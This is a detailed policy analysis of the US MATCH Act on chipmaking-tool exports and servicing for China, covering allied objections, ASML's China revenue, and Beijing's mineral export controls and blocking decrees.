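The substitute drops Huawei's name but still covers any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, so the omission matters less than it seems. Hua Hong gains more because its older plants would escape the restrictions on parts and servicing for listed facilities, though not the countrywide ban on immersion machines. The substitute is stricter on one point, since it would bar officials from using the extension to accept allied controls with less practical effect than American ones.

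The House text expires after five years, while the Senate version would last until Congress changed the law. ChinaTalk's description of the controls as "almost immutable" once they are in a statute would therefore apply only to the Senate version, and only until such a change.

### Why supporters want control over servicing

A ban on sales can't remove the machines China already has, more than 300 by most counts, but a ban on servicing might gradually make them less useful. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that no other input to China's AI chips is as easy to control as DUV lithography, because few companies make the machines and their engineers have to keep servicing them. It says that ending this service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years (FDD Action, 2026).

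*The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) described American pressure on the Dutch government over servicing two years before the bill. American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, according to ChinaTalk, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to close most ways around a ban. The definition covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote help with adjusting a process, so an ASML engineer who gave advice by video call from Veldhoven would need a licence.

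Chinese fabs are particularly exposed because multiple patterning leaves little room for alignment errors, as Tom's Hardware notes. Suppose again that each exposure ruins 1 percent of the dies, and that poor upkeep raises this to 2 percent:

| Process | Dies that survive at 1% loss | Dies that survive at 2% loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 exposures, as with EUV | 82% | 67% |
| 60 exposures, with multiple patterning | 55% | 30% |

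With these illustrative percentages, the same decline in upkeep cuts output by almost half at the fab that uses multiple patterning and by less than a fifth at the other. A neglected machine would also break down more often, so the number of wafers would fall as well as the share of good dies.

It is much less clear how fast a real machine would decline. FDD Action's "few years" is an advocate's estimate, and nobody seems to have published measurements of how a DUV machine performs after its maker stops supporting it. The rate would depend on how many spare parts the fab had stored, which parts failed first and whether local engineers could calibrate the optics and stages.

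Experience with American tools suggests that a servicing ban could take effect slowly. The United States restricted its companies' support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, yet SMIC still makes AI chips. This evidence is only partial because ASML kept servicing the lithography machines, which are probably the hardest to maintain without help. Critics of the bill also expect Chinese companies to hire ASML's local staff and take machines apart to learn how to repair them. A gradual loss of output seems more likely than a sudden stop, but neither side has the data to estimate how quickly output would fall.

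Servicing controls also appeal to Washington because they can be used after a machine is sold. The Dutch government can't reverse a sale once ASML has delivered the machine, but it can later withdraw the licence to service it. The threat of withdrawal works only while Chinese fabs depend on ASML's servicing, and carrying it out gives them a strong reason to learn to do without it.

### From committee to the defence bill

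The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by amuse on X that opposes the bill. Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, jointly called for this on 12 November, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

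Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

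The defence bill would also include two related measures. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export. Together they partly address the complaint that Washington asks allies to give up sales while American companies keep theirs. But as Eastland describes it, the Overwatch Act targets chips a generation ahead of the H200, which Commerce has been licensing for China.

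As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Congress had not yet published the final defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got another chip-export measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The 2026 measures had survived the negotiations between the House and Senate, when an administration usually seeks its last changes.

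The negotiators reportedly made few changes, but one affects the part of the bill that supporters valued most. Toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from the work outright. Commerce could refuse every servicing application or approve most of them, so the pressure on China's existing machines would again depend on the administration, whose discretion the sponsors had set out to limit. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* also reports that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House substitute.

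## The case of allied governments and toolmakers against the bill

The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export, however generous the terms. Giving allies more time and softening the rule on servicing would not address that objection. ASML objects because it would lose sales, so a compromise on servicing might satisfy the company and still leave the government opposed.

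### What The Hague wants to decide for itself

The fullest statement of the Dutch position comes from the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the record of written answers to parliament. He says every country is responsible for its own export-control law. The cabinet, he says, shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, and national security is decisive when it sets controls. But he calls the Dutch approach "surgical" and says an export control is not an export ban. Under the EU's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, Dutch officials judge each application on its merits and apply the same policy to every destination.

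The MATCH Act singles out China and a few other countries and tells officials to refuse exports to them by default. The Dutch could no longer approve a machine for a fab that makes car chips while refusing one for a fab that makes AI processors. The bill's sponsors don't trust that distinction, because a Chinese company can move a machine from one fab to the other.

The Dutch can point to export limits they set themselves. When the government widened its licensing of DUV machines in September 2024, Sjoerdsma's predecessor, Reinette Klever, said she had done it "for reasons of security", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). In April 2025 the government added some measuring and inspection tools, according to its *Klever* (2025). These limits applied to products that ASML and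 other Dutch companies were selling, which suggests that the argument about sovereignty is not just an excuse to protect revenue.

The Dutch claim to treat all countries alike is weaker. ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV machine to China, so the case-by-case process always has the same result for EUV. A sponsor of the bill could fairly ask why immersion machines should be treated differently. The best Dutch answer is probably that immersion machines have far more civilian uses than EUV machines.

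In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling what American companies can't. He threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan didn't fall in line, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025).

Sjoerdsma presented the Dutch case to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress in Washington in June 2026. In The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he says that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands must happen "on a voluntary basis". He has since said more bluntly that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven." According to Zhang, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a November visit to Beijing that the Dutch aim was to stop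 the bill from passing.

In his answers to parliament, Sjoerdsma first objects on principle, then lists possible damage to chip companies' revenue and market position as an additional concern. Other Dutch politicians combine the two objections. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the lawmaker Nicole Maes calling the bill disastrous for ASML "and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

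### Support from Berlin, silence from Tokyo

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua. As China's state news agency, Xinhua has an interest in playing up a Western split, but it was relaying a report by POLITICO. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another, and that nothing was leaking through Europe's existing controls. His claim about leaks is hard to compare with the complaints of John Moolenaar's House committee on China, because those mostly concern sales that Dutch law allowed.

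Berlin has published no widely known, detailed case against the bill, but Germany has a clear industrial interest. Zeiss makes the optics for both ASML's immersion and EUV machines, so it would lose business with every machine ASML couldn't sell in China. Zeiss has warned of a disproportionate burden on European technology companies. Trumpf has less at stake directly, because ASML uses Trumpf's large laser only in EUV machines, which China already can't buy.

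European governments also rank threats differently from Washington. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that the bill needs allies who agree on the threat, while Europe's main security problem is Russia. A Dutch minister who fully accepted the American case on China could still resent the burden it imposes while doubting American help against Moscow.

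Tokyo's position is much harder to establish because no Japanese minister is known to have spoken publicly for or against the bill. Japan's past controls are the best guide. In July 2023 it began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, said "We don't have one specific country in mind", as investingLive (2023) reported. An unnamed Japanese official told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with the American rules and said a government need only control the item, without naming a country, according to Verdict. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), which explains a later round of controls, describes Japan as a responsible holder of technology working in cooperation with other countries.

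Japan shares the Dutch preference for rules that don't name China, but it has more reason to avoid an open fight with Washington. It is financing American factories under a tariff agreement, and in October its industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, praised one of them, a chip plant (Tuoi Tre News, *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge*, 2026). Japan also has its own dispute with Beijing, and in September it protested against China's measures on dichlorosilane (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026).

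Hamamoto (2026), in *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff*, expects Japan to coordinate closely with Washington and present the outcome as its own judgement, as it did in 2023. He sells export-compliance software and quotes no official on the bill, so his prediction is an informed guess. If he is right, Japan could satisfy the bill quietly and leave the Dutch to resist alone.

### How much of ASML's business is in China

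Estimates of ASML's exposure differ because some count only machines and others include servicing. They also cover different periods, and Chinese orders vary a lot over time.

| Period | China's share | Measured against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 15% | machine sales |
| 2024 | about 40% | machine sales |
| 2025 | 33% | machine sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | all sales, with servicing |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% | machine sales |
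| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | machine sales |
| 2026, expected | about 20% | all sales, with servicing |

The two figures for 2025 fit together. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion that year, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrades and €24.5 billion from machines:

29.1% × 32.7 ≈ €9.5 billion from China in all

33% × 24.5 ≈ €8.1 billion from machines sold there

ASML earned the difference, about €1.4 billion, from servicing and upgrading machines in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33 percent to total revenue, which overstates Chinese sales by more than €1 billion.

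The same article reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Servicing in China brought in only about 4 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, so his estimate probably includes lost machine sales. Based on 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be about €4.7 billion a year.

Some of those sales may disappear even without the bill. IO+ says the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, a sales ban would do little to stop them before about 2030, which is a point against the bill. But ASML has already booked the revenue from those machines and can't expect the two companies to keep buying at the old rate.

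Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials depend on China more than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, which puts ASML's China share at 19 percent for the first nine months of 2026. AI Frontiers' account of the 2024 controls put China at 45 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue. Japanese toolmakers have relied on sales to China for years. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), a reporter put China at 33 percent of their sales in fiscal 2021.

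These companies wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because the countrywide ban covers only particular tools and many Chinese plants that make ordinary chips could still buy the rest. The ban on immersion machines would also hurt Tokyo Electron indirectly, since a fab that can't add a lithography machine doesn't need another coater-developer to go with it. Applied Materials already faces American restrictions at China's advanced fabs, so it would lose some Chinese sales but gain from similar limits on its Japanese rival.

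### Do Chinese sales pay for the research?

Toolmakers' defenders say that revenue from China funds the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese rivals. The sums are large enough to make this plausible. At ASML's gross margin of about 52 percent in late 2025, losing €4.7 billion in sales would cut gross profit by about €2.4 billion, compared with average research spending of €3.3 billion a year from 2019 to 2025.

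But a company calculates its operating income after paying for research. If Dassen's estimate is right, ASML could lose the Chinese business, keep its research budget and still have more than four-fifths of its operating income. It would have less left if his estimate assumed cuts to research. ASML's recent results also suggest that it doesn't depend on China for its profits. Its gross margin rose by about six percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while China's share of sales was falling.

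The risk is greater for companies that sell more to China. If a toolmaker's other costs stay the same, the fall in its operating income is roughly:

fall in operating income = share of sales lost × gross margin / operating margin

A company with a gross margin of 50 percent and an operating margin of 30 percent (illustrative figures) would lose 25 percent of its operating income if sales fell by 15 percent, and 75 percent if sales fell by 45 percent. Even after the larger loss, it would make a profit after paying for all its research, but its shareholders would probably press it to spend less. The claim that Chinese sales support research is therefore reasonable for Tokyo Electron in an extreme case and weak for ASML, which has more orders than it can fill.

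### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese replacement

A lost sale can also help a competitor. Dassen argued in October that the proposed restrictions would accelerate China's development of rival technology. China already has the money and engineers, so this argument is mainly about customers. As long as a Chinese fab can buy from ASML, it has little reason to risk its output on an inferior local machine. If it can't, a Chinese toolmaker gets orders and, perhaps more usefully, a production line where it can find and fix its machines' faults.

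Supporters of the bill reply that China has sought self-sufficiency with or without export controls. It published its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* in 2015, seven years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. They argue that continued Dutch sales can't persuade China to hold back, and that every machine the Netherlands delivers helps China make AI chips in the meantime.

Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Controls tightened during that period, but a state programme that started earlier was also under way. The record so far is consistent with either explanation for the growth, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

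Both sides could be right. China funds its toolmakers because of Beijing's plan, but a ban could still make Chinese fabs use those toolmakers' products sooner. In that case, the bill would reduce China's output of AI chips for some years but also end its dependence on ASML sooner. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive could accept that trade, but it looks much worse to a company that hopes to be selling lithography machines in 2040.

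### Nvidia's permitted sales

European politicians also accuse Washington of a double standard because it wants to stop sales of Dutch machines to China while letting Nvidia sell AI chips there. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told POLITICO that this "doesn't make any sense" (quoted in Freedom Bunker). Bernd Lange, a German member, has made a similar complaint.

The numbers partly support the charge. In six months, Commerce approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to China, more than half the number of accelerators that Huawei could build from its reported HBM stockpile. The bill could even increase Nvidia's business, since Chinese companies that could buy fewer chips from Huawei would want more from abroad.

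One defence of the bill resembles the case for selling China finished chips but not HBM on its own. An H200 adds one accelerator to a data centre and becomes outdated in a few years, while an immersion machine can print chips for decades. The sponsors can't easily use that defence, because they justify the bill by the military uses of AI, and an H200 can serve those uses as well as a Huawei chip can.

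The sponsors didn't approve Nvidia's sales, however. Several lawmakers promoting the MATCH Act also want to restrict chip exports, and they called for three other export-control bills to be added to the defence bill alongside it. Their complaint is partly with the administration. This makes little difference to the Dutch government, because one branch of the American government would still be blocking Dutch sales while another licensed American ones. The AI Overwatch Act would probably leave Nvidia's H200 sales untouched.

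### The effect on ordinary chips

Immersion machines also make chips unrelated to AI. According to Hindustan Times, China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in huge numbers. China couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

The physics explains why this generation needs the same machine as Huawei's AI processors. The finest wiring in a typical 28-nanometre process has a half-pitch of about 45 nanometres. An immersion machine can print 43 in one exposure. The older "dry" machines, which have no water under the lens and a numerical aperture of about 0.93, fall short:

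0.3 × 193 / 0.93 ≈ 62 nm

A fab could make 45-nanometre chips on a dry lithography machine with two exposures, but the extra cost is hard to absorb on low-priced chips.

A sales ban would limit growth but leave existing production running. Chipmakers elsewhere could order the machines China didn't get, though a new fab takes years to build and its chips might cost more. Restrictions on parts and repairs could do damage sooner. The House texts apply them to SMIC's older plants as well as its advanced ones, so a carmaker could lose its supply of chips because of a rule aimed at AI processors. Commerce could prevent this by licensing repairs at the older plants, which is close to the case-by-case approach the Dutch already favour.

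Memory buyers face a similar problem. They have been counting on new Chinese supply to lower prices, but CXMT, which has 9 percent of the DRAM market, is one of the chipmakers the bill singles out. Its stockpile of machines should let it keep expanding for a while under a sales ban, but those machines will still need parts and repairs.

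## The Chinese case and the materials that China controls

Beijing, like the Dutch government, objects to Washington deciding what a company in a third country may sell. It also objects to export controls that American allies have adopted themselves. Unlike the Dutch, it controls materials that chipmakers can't easily buy elsewhere, and it has repeatedly restricted their export since 2023.

### Beijing's argument

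MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, responded to the MATCH Act on 25 April 2026, three days after the House committee approved it. The ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls", warned that the bill would disrupt chip supply chains worldwide, and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. It used almost the same words in June about American moves to close loopholes in the chip rules, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

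In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a Chinese ministry as saying that Washington had "arbitrarily interfered" in Chinese companies' trade with other countries. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. Beijing presents such steps as responses to American restrictions.

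Part of this case is strong, since immersion lithography machines have civilian uses and the US Commerce Department has itself approved sales of advanced AI chips to China. But these statements include no test for telling a legitimate security control from an abusive one, and Beijing defends its mineral controls on security grounds too.

Chinese commentators add that the controls backfire. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst quoted by Global Times, argues that Japan's restrictions pushed Chinese companies to develop alternatives and reduced sales by Japanese toolmakers. Five of these toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, down 10 or 12 percent (the article gives both figures). China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

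Those figures show lost sales but not their cause. Nikkei Asia, which compiled them, attributed the decline to Beijing's promotion of China's own industry. Beijing also wants the controls lifted, which is odd if they strengthen China. Both can be true only if the controls hurt China now and help it later, which is probably close to what Chinese officials believe.

### Where fabs use the materials

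The shares below come from Akimitsu and from US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The Survey gives no share for germanium but ranks China as the largest producer.

| Material | China's share | Main uses in chipmaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | lasers, radio chips and power chips |
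| Germanium | largest producer | silicon-germanium layers in transistors |
| Antimony | 36% of mining | additive in some silicon wafers |
| Rare earths | 69% of mining, 90% of processing | magnets in tools, chamber coatings, polishing |
| Tungsten | 79% of production | electrical contacts in logic and memory |

A silicon logic die contains practically no gallium, although Akimitsu treats the metal as an input to AI chips. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make compact power supplies and lasers for optical links, both of which AI data centres use. Losing the supply of gallium would therefore affect the equipment around a B200 before it affected the chip itself.

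Germanium matters more directly to advanced logic. For the newest transistors, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. It then etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving thin sheets of silicon that carry the current. Each wafer needs very little germanium, but the process doesn't work without it. Antimony is easier to replace, since fabs can often use arsenic or phosphorus instead.

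In chipmaking, rare earths mostly go into the tools. Lithography machines move their wafer stages with powerful magnets, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to some magnets so that they keep their strength when hot. Yttrium oxide coats the inside of etching chambers, where plasma would otherwise erode the walls and release particles onto the wafer. A shortage of magnets would delay new machines, while a shortage of yttrium would also affect fabs already running, because the coated parts wear out.

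### Why the concentration is in refining

Akimitsu finds that the concentration index rises from 5,054 for mining to 8,100 for refining in rare earths, from 6,114 to 8,649 in graphite, and even in copper from 1,206 to 2,584. For every mineral with reported reserves, he finds that the reserves are less concentrated than either mining or refining.

Gallium has no deposits of its own, but bauxite contains traces of it. An alumina refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda, takes out the alumina and reuses the liquid. The gallium dissolves too and builds up with each cycle, until the refinery can collect it on a resin. Chinese refineries added this step on a large scale, prices fell, and producers elsewhere closed.

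Rare earths are hard to refine because they are chemically so alike. A plant mixes a solution of them with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, then repeats the process. Suppose each round raises the ratio between two elements by half. Starting from equal amounts, a purity of 99.9 percent takes about 17 rounds:

1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985 parts to 1

A real plant needs hundreds of tanks because it has to separate more than a dozen elements while losing little of each. It also produces acidic and sometimes radioactive waste, which helped drive the business out of richer countries.

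Akimitsu concludes that governments can change this concentration by building capacity, since geology didn't cause it. He is right, but a new refinery takes years of work and needs a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

### The gallium and germanium controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, a month after the Dutch government announced its first limits on DUV machines. Exports of both metals fell to zero that month while companies waited for permits. China extended the licence requirement to antimony in September 2024.

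On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM, MOFCOM tightened its export controls. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the first clause of its notice banned sales of any dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and required stricter review of graphite exports.

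Gallium and germanium prices outside China roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and antimony prices more than tripled during 2024. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused American shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. But no chip fab is known to have stopped production. Even before the ban, American buyers had received almost no gallium or germanium metal directly from China in 2024.

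### Rare earths and foreign-made goods

The rare-earth controls did more damage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. In May, Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Several carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan halted production lines because they had kept only small stocks of magnets and couldn't finish cars without them.

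On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added more rare earths, refining technology and equipment to its export controls. It also claimed authority over certain goods made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review each application to use the goods for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the tools that produce either.

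This rule was Beijing's version of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, and it gave China a power that Chinese officials say no country should have. They could call it a response because Washington had extended its Entity List restrictions ten days earlier to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. In November, China suspended the October rules before their claim over foreign-made goods took effect, so nobody knows how well Beijing could have enforced that claim. Foreign manufacturers would have had to trace small amounts of material through many suppliers, and Chinese officials would have had to detect violations abroad.

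The threat worked anyway. China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. The most telling evidence of Chinese leverage is that Washington suspended one of its own export controls, the new ownership rule, for a year as part of the truce.

### The Nexperia dispute

Beijing has exploited China's position in chip packaging as well as in minerals. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors. It makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order intended to stop the company from moving operations to China. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent control.

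China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers ran short of parts within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. The parts cost cents and other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it. In November China exempted civilian shipments, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

The company stayed split, and each side set about building the production step that the other had cut off. The Chinese subsidiary declared its independence, while the European headquarters stopped sending it wafers and said it had not received payment, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). By March 2026 the Chinese side said it was producing its own chips on 12-inch wafers. The European side was expanding its plants outside China and expected deliveries to return gradually to normal during 2026.

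The lawsuits have continued. In May, Wingtech sued in a Chinese court for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It also demanded that Nexperia reverse the Dutch measures or hand over the main operating company for free. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia filed its own claim for that amount in the Netherlands in November. Wingtech rejects the claim. The Amsterdam court later placed new limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

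### Pressure on Japan

On 6 January 2026, during the dispute over Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any other user who might help strengthen it. The ban also applied to resale from third countries. Its wording gives Chinese officials a lot of discretion, since they could read it as either covering or exempting a company that supplies both carmakers and the defence industry. China later imposed controls on individual Japanese companies.

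The effect on Japanese chipmaking is hard to measure. Japan has not received the relief that the United States has, and BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* says it is unclear whether Japan will get similar treatment on rare earths.

The deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane differ because they restrict what China buys. Fabs use this gas to form thin films on wafers. ABC News reports that since 8 September Chinese importers have had to pay customs a cash deposit of up to 99.2 percent of a shipment's value, so a $100,000 shipment can tie up another $99,200. The measure is provisional until an anti-dumping investigation ends.

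Japan leads in the ultrapure grade of the gas that chipmakers need. A Chinese fab with no good local supplier will probably pay the added cost of the deposits, because the gas is a small part of the cost of a wafer. The deposits hurt Shin-Etsu and other Japanese exporters only to the extent that Chinese producers can match their purity.

### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

Two decrees published in April 2026 let Beijing punish companies that comply with foreign controls. Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 834, on supply chains, on 31 March, and the government published it on 7 April. It published Decree 835, on foreign laws that apply outside their home countries, on 13 April. Both took effect immediately.

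Under Decree 834, Chinese officials can investigate a foreign company that breaks off normal business with Chinese customers or discriminates against them. The officials can also restrict the company's trade with China, forbid Chinese companies to deal with it and bar its staff from the country. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the decree could cover a company that refuses a sale because of another country's export controls.

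Under Decree 835, once the justice ministry finds a foreign measure unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The government can put foreign companies that implement or promote the measure on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets and restrict their trade. Debevoise notes that promoting a measure could include lobbying for it. Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue those who enforce it.

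Beijing's position is again inconsistent. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the decree also gives China authority over conduct abroad that has a sufficient connection to the country.

China's older rules, from 2021, fit ASML's situation even better. They cover foreign laws that improperly restrict trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and they let MOFCOM order people not to obey those laws. An American order stopping ASML from repairing a machine at SMIC would be such a restriction. ASML's Chinese subsidiary could then be sued in China for obeying the American order, or penalized by the US for ignoring it. If the Dutch government imposed the limit itself, China would have a weaker claim under these rules, though it could still use Decree 834.

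Beijing has begun to use these powers, but not yet in a chip case. On 2 May MOFCOM issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026). The law firm Linklaters reports that on 15 May the justice ministry made its first finding under Decree 835, about a European Commission subsidy investigation. Debevoise cautions that China has used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely, so the practical risk is hard to judge.

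### How long a cutoff would hurt

Governments and companies can reduce the effect of a gallium ban by stockpiling. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of gallium a year. At $1,000 a kilogram, well above the price at the end of 2024, a year's supply would cost $20 million, less than a tenth of the price of one EUV machine. It would fill about 3.4 cubic metres and, unlike photoresist, would not spoil in storage.

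Rare earths are harder to stockpile usefully. Stored dysprosium helps a toolmaker only if someone outside China can turn it into the right alloy and magnet. Finished magnets come in many shapes and grades, so a government can't easily know which ones to buy.

Recycling meets part of the demand for some metals. About 30 percent of the germanium manufacturers use is recycled, and makers of gallium arsenide wafers recover much of their own scrap. But the amount of scrap depends on how much manufacturers produce, so recycling can't grow quickly when new metal runs short.

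New refineries could end the dependence on Chinese gallium within a few years. A project backed by the United States, Japan and Australia is meant to recover about 100 tonnes a year from an alumina refinery in Western Australia, and another planned in Louisiana could produce up to 50. Their combined output would equal about a fifth of the world's 2024 output and more than seven times American consumption. But both projects are still plans, and Chinese producers could cut prices once the plants open. The US government has already guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, to protect it from such price cuts.

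China's export controls on metals leak through other countries, as US controls on HBM do. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in the nearly three years before that. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of the oxide probably came from China.

An export ban costs China little at first. All the primary gallium produced in 2024 was worth less than $500 million at prices outside China, compared with the €9.5 billion that ASML earned in China in 2025. A ban costs China more later, when customers find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in mining and processing elsewhere. Over more than a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but China remained the main supplier.

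### Who can replace the other's supplies sooner

The table compares the materials where China's position is strongest with the foreign inputs it lacks. The times are rough judgements based on available plans and estimates, and a breakthrough could shorten the Chinese ones.

| Input | Who lacks it under a cutoff | When shortages begin | Time to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium | United States | months, or longer with a stockpile | one to three years |
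| Heavy rare earths and magnets | United States and allies | weeks to months | five years or more |
| HBM | China | when its stockpile runs out | several years |
| EUV machines | China | already without them | probably the 2030s |

Trump told reporters in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within 10 months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic, since China dominates refining and makes 94 percent of rare-earth magnets. In Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026), Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University professor and former adviser to China's foreign ministry, predicts that the Americans will keep coming back to ask for magnets, and he is probably right for the next few years.

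China's controls can do damage within weeks, while the American ones act more slowly but are likely to last for years. Beijing is therefore strongest in a short confrontation, before new refineries open and while the other side's stocks are low.

### The truce and its two deadlines

Trump and Xi Jinping reached the current truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China then suspended the October rare-earth rules and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not lift its other controls:

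| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Tariff relief | extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth rules of October 2025 | suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| General refusal of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard exports to the US | suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter review of graphite exports to the US | suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ordinary licences for the same minerals | still required |
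| Dual-use exports to the US military | still banned |

Both January dates are correct, but they apply to different measures. MOFCOM extended the first group on 9 November and the minerals on 24 November. According to UDN, during the suspension officials handle applications to export gallium to American companies under the normal licensing rules and no longer generally refuse them.

The status of the April 2025 rare-earth controls is less clear. The Next Web describes them as partly suspended, while other accounts mention only the rules added in October. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in World Journal, says that dysprosium and terbium are not part of the minerals extension.

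In a call on 6 November, treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Vice-Premier He Lifeng that China had fallen short of its commitments on rare-earth supplies and farm purchases. UDN also cites an unnamed think tank's claim that rare-earth exports to the United States fell 75 percent in the year after Busan. That figure is weak evidence without the think tank's name or method. Still, slow licensing could reduce supply without breaking the formal truce.

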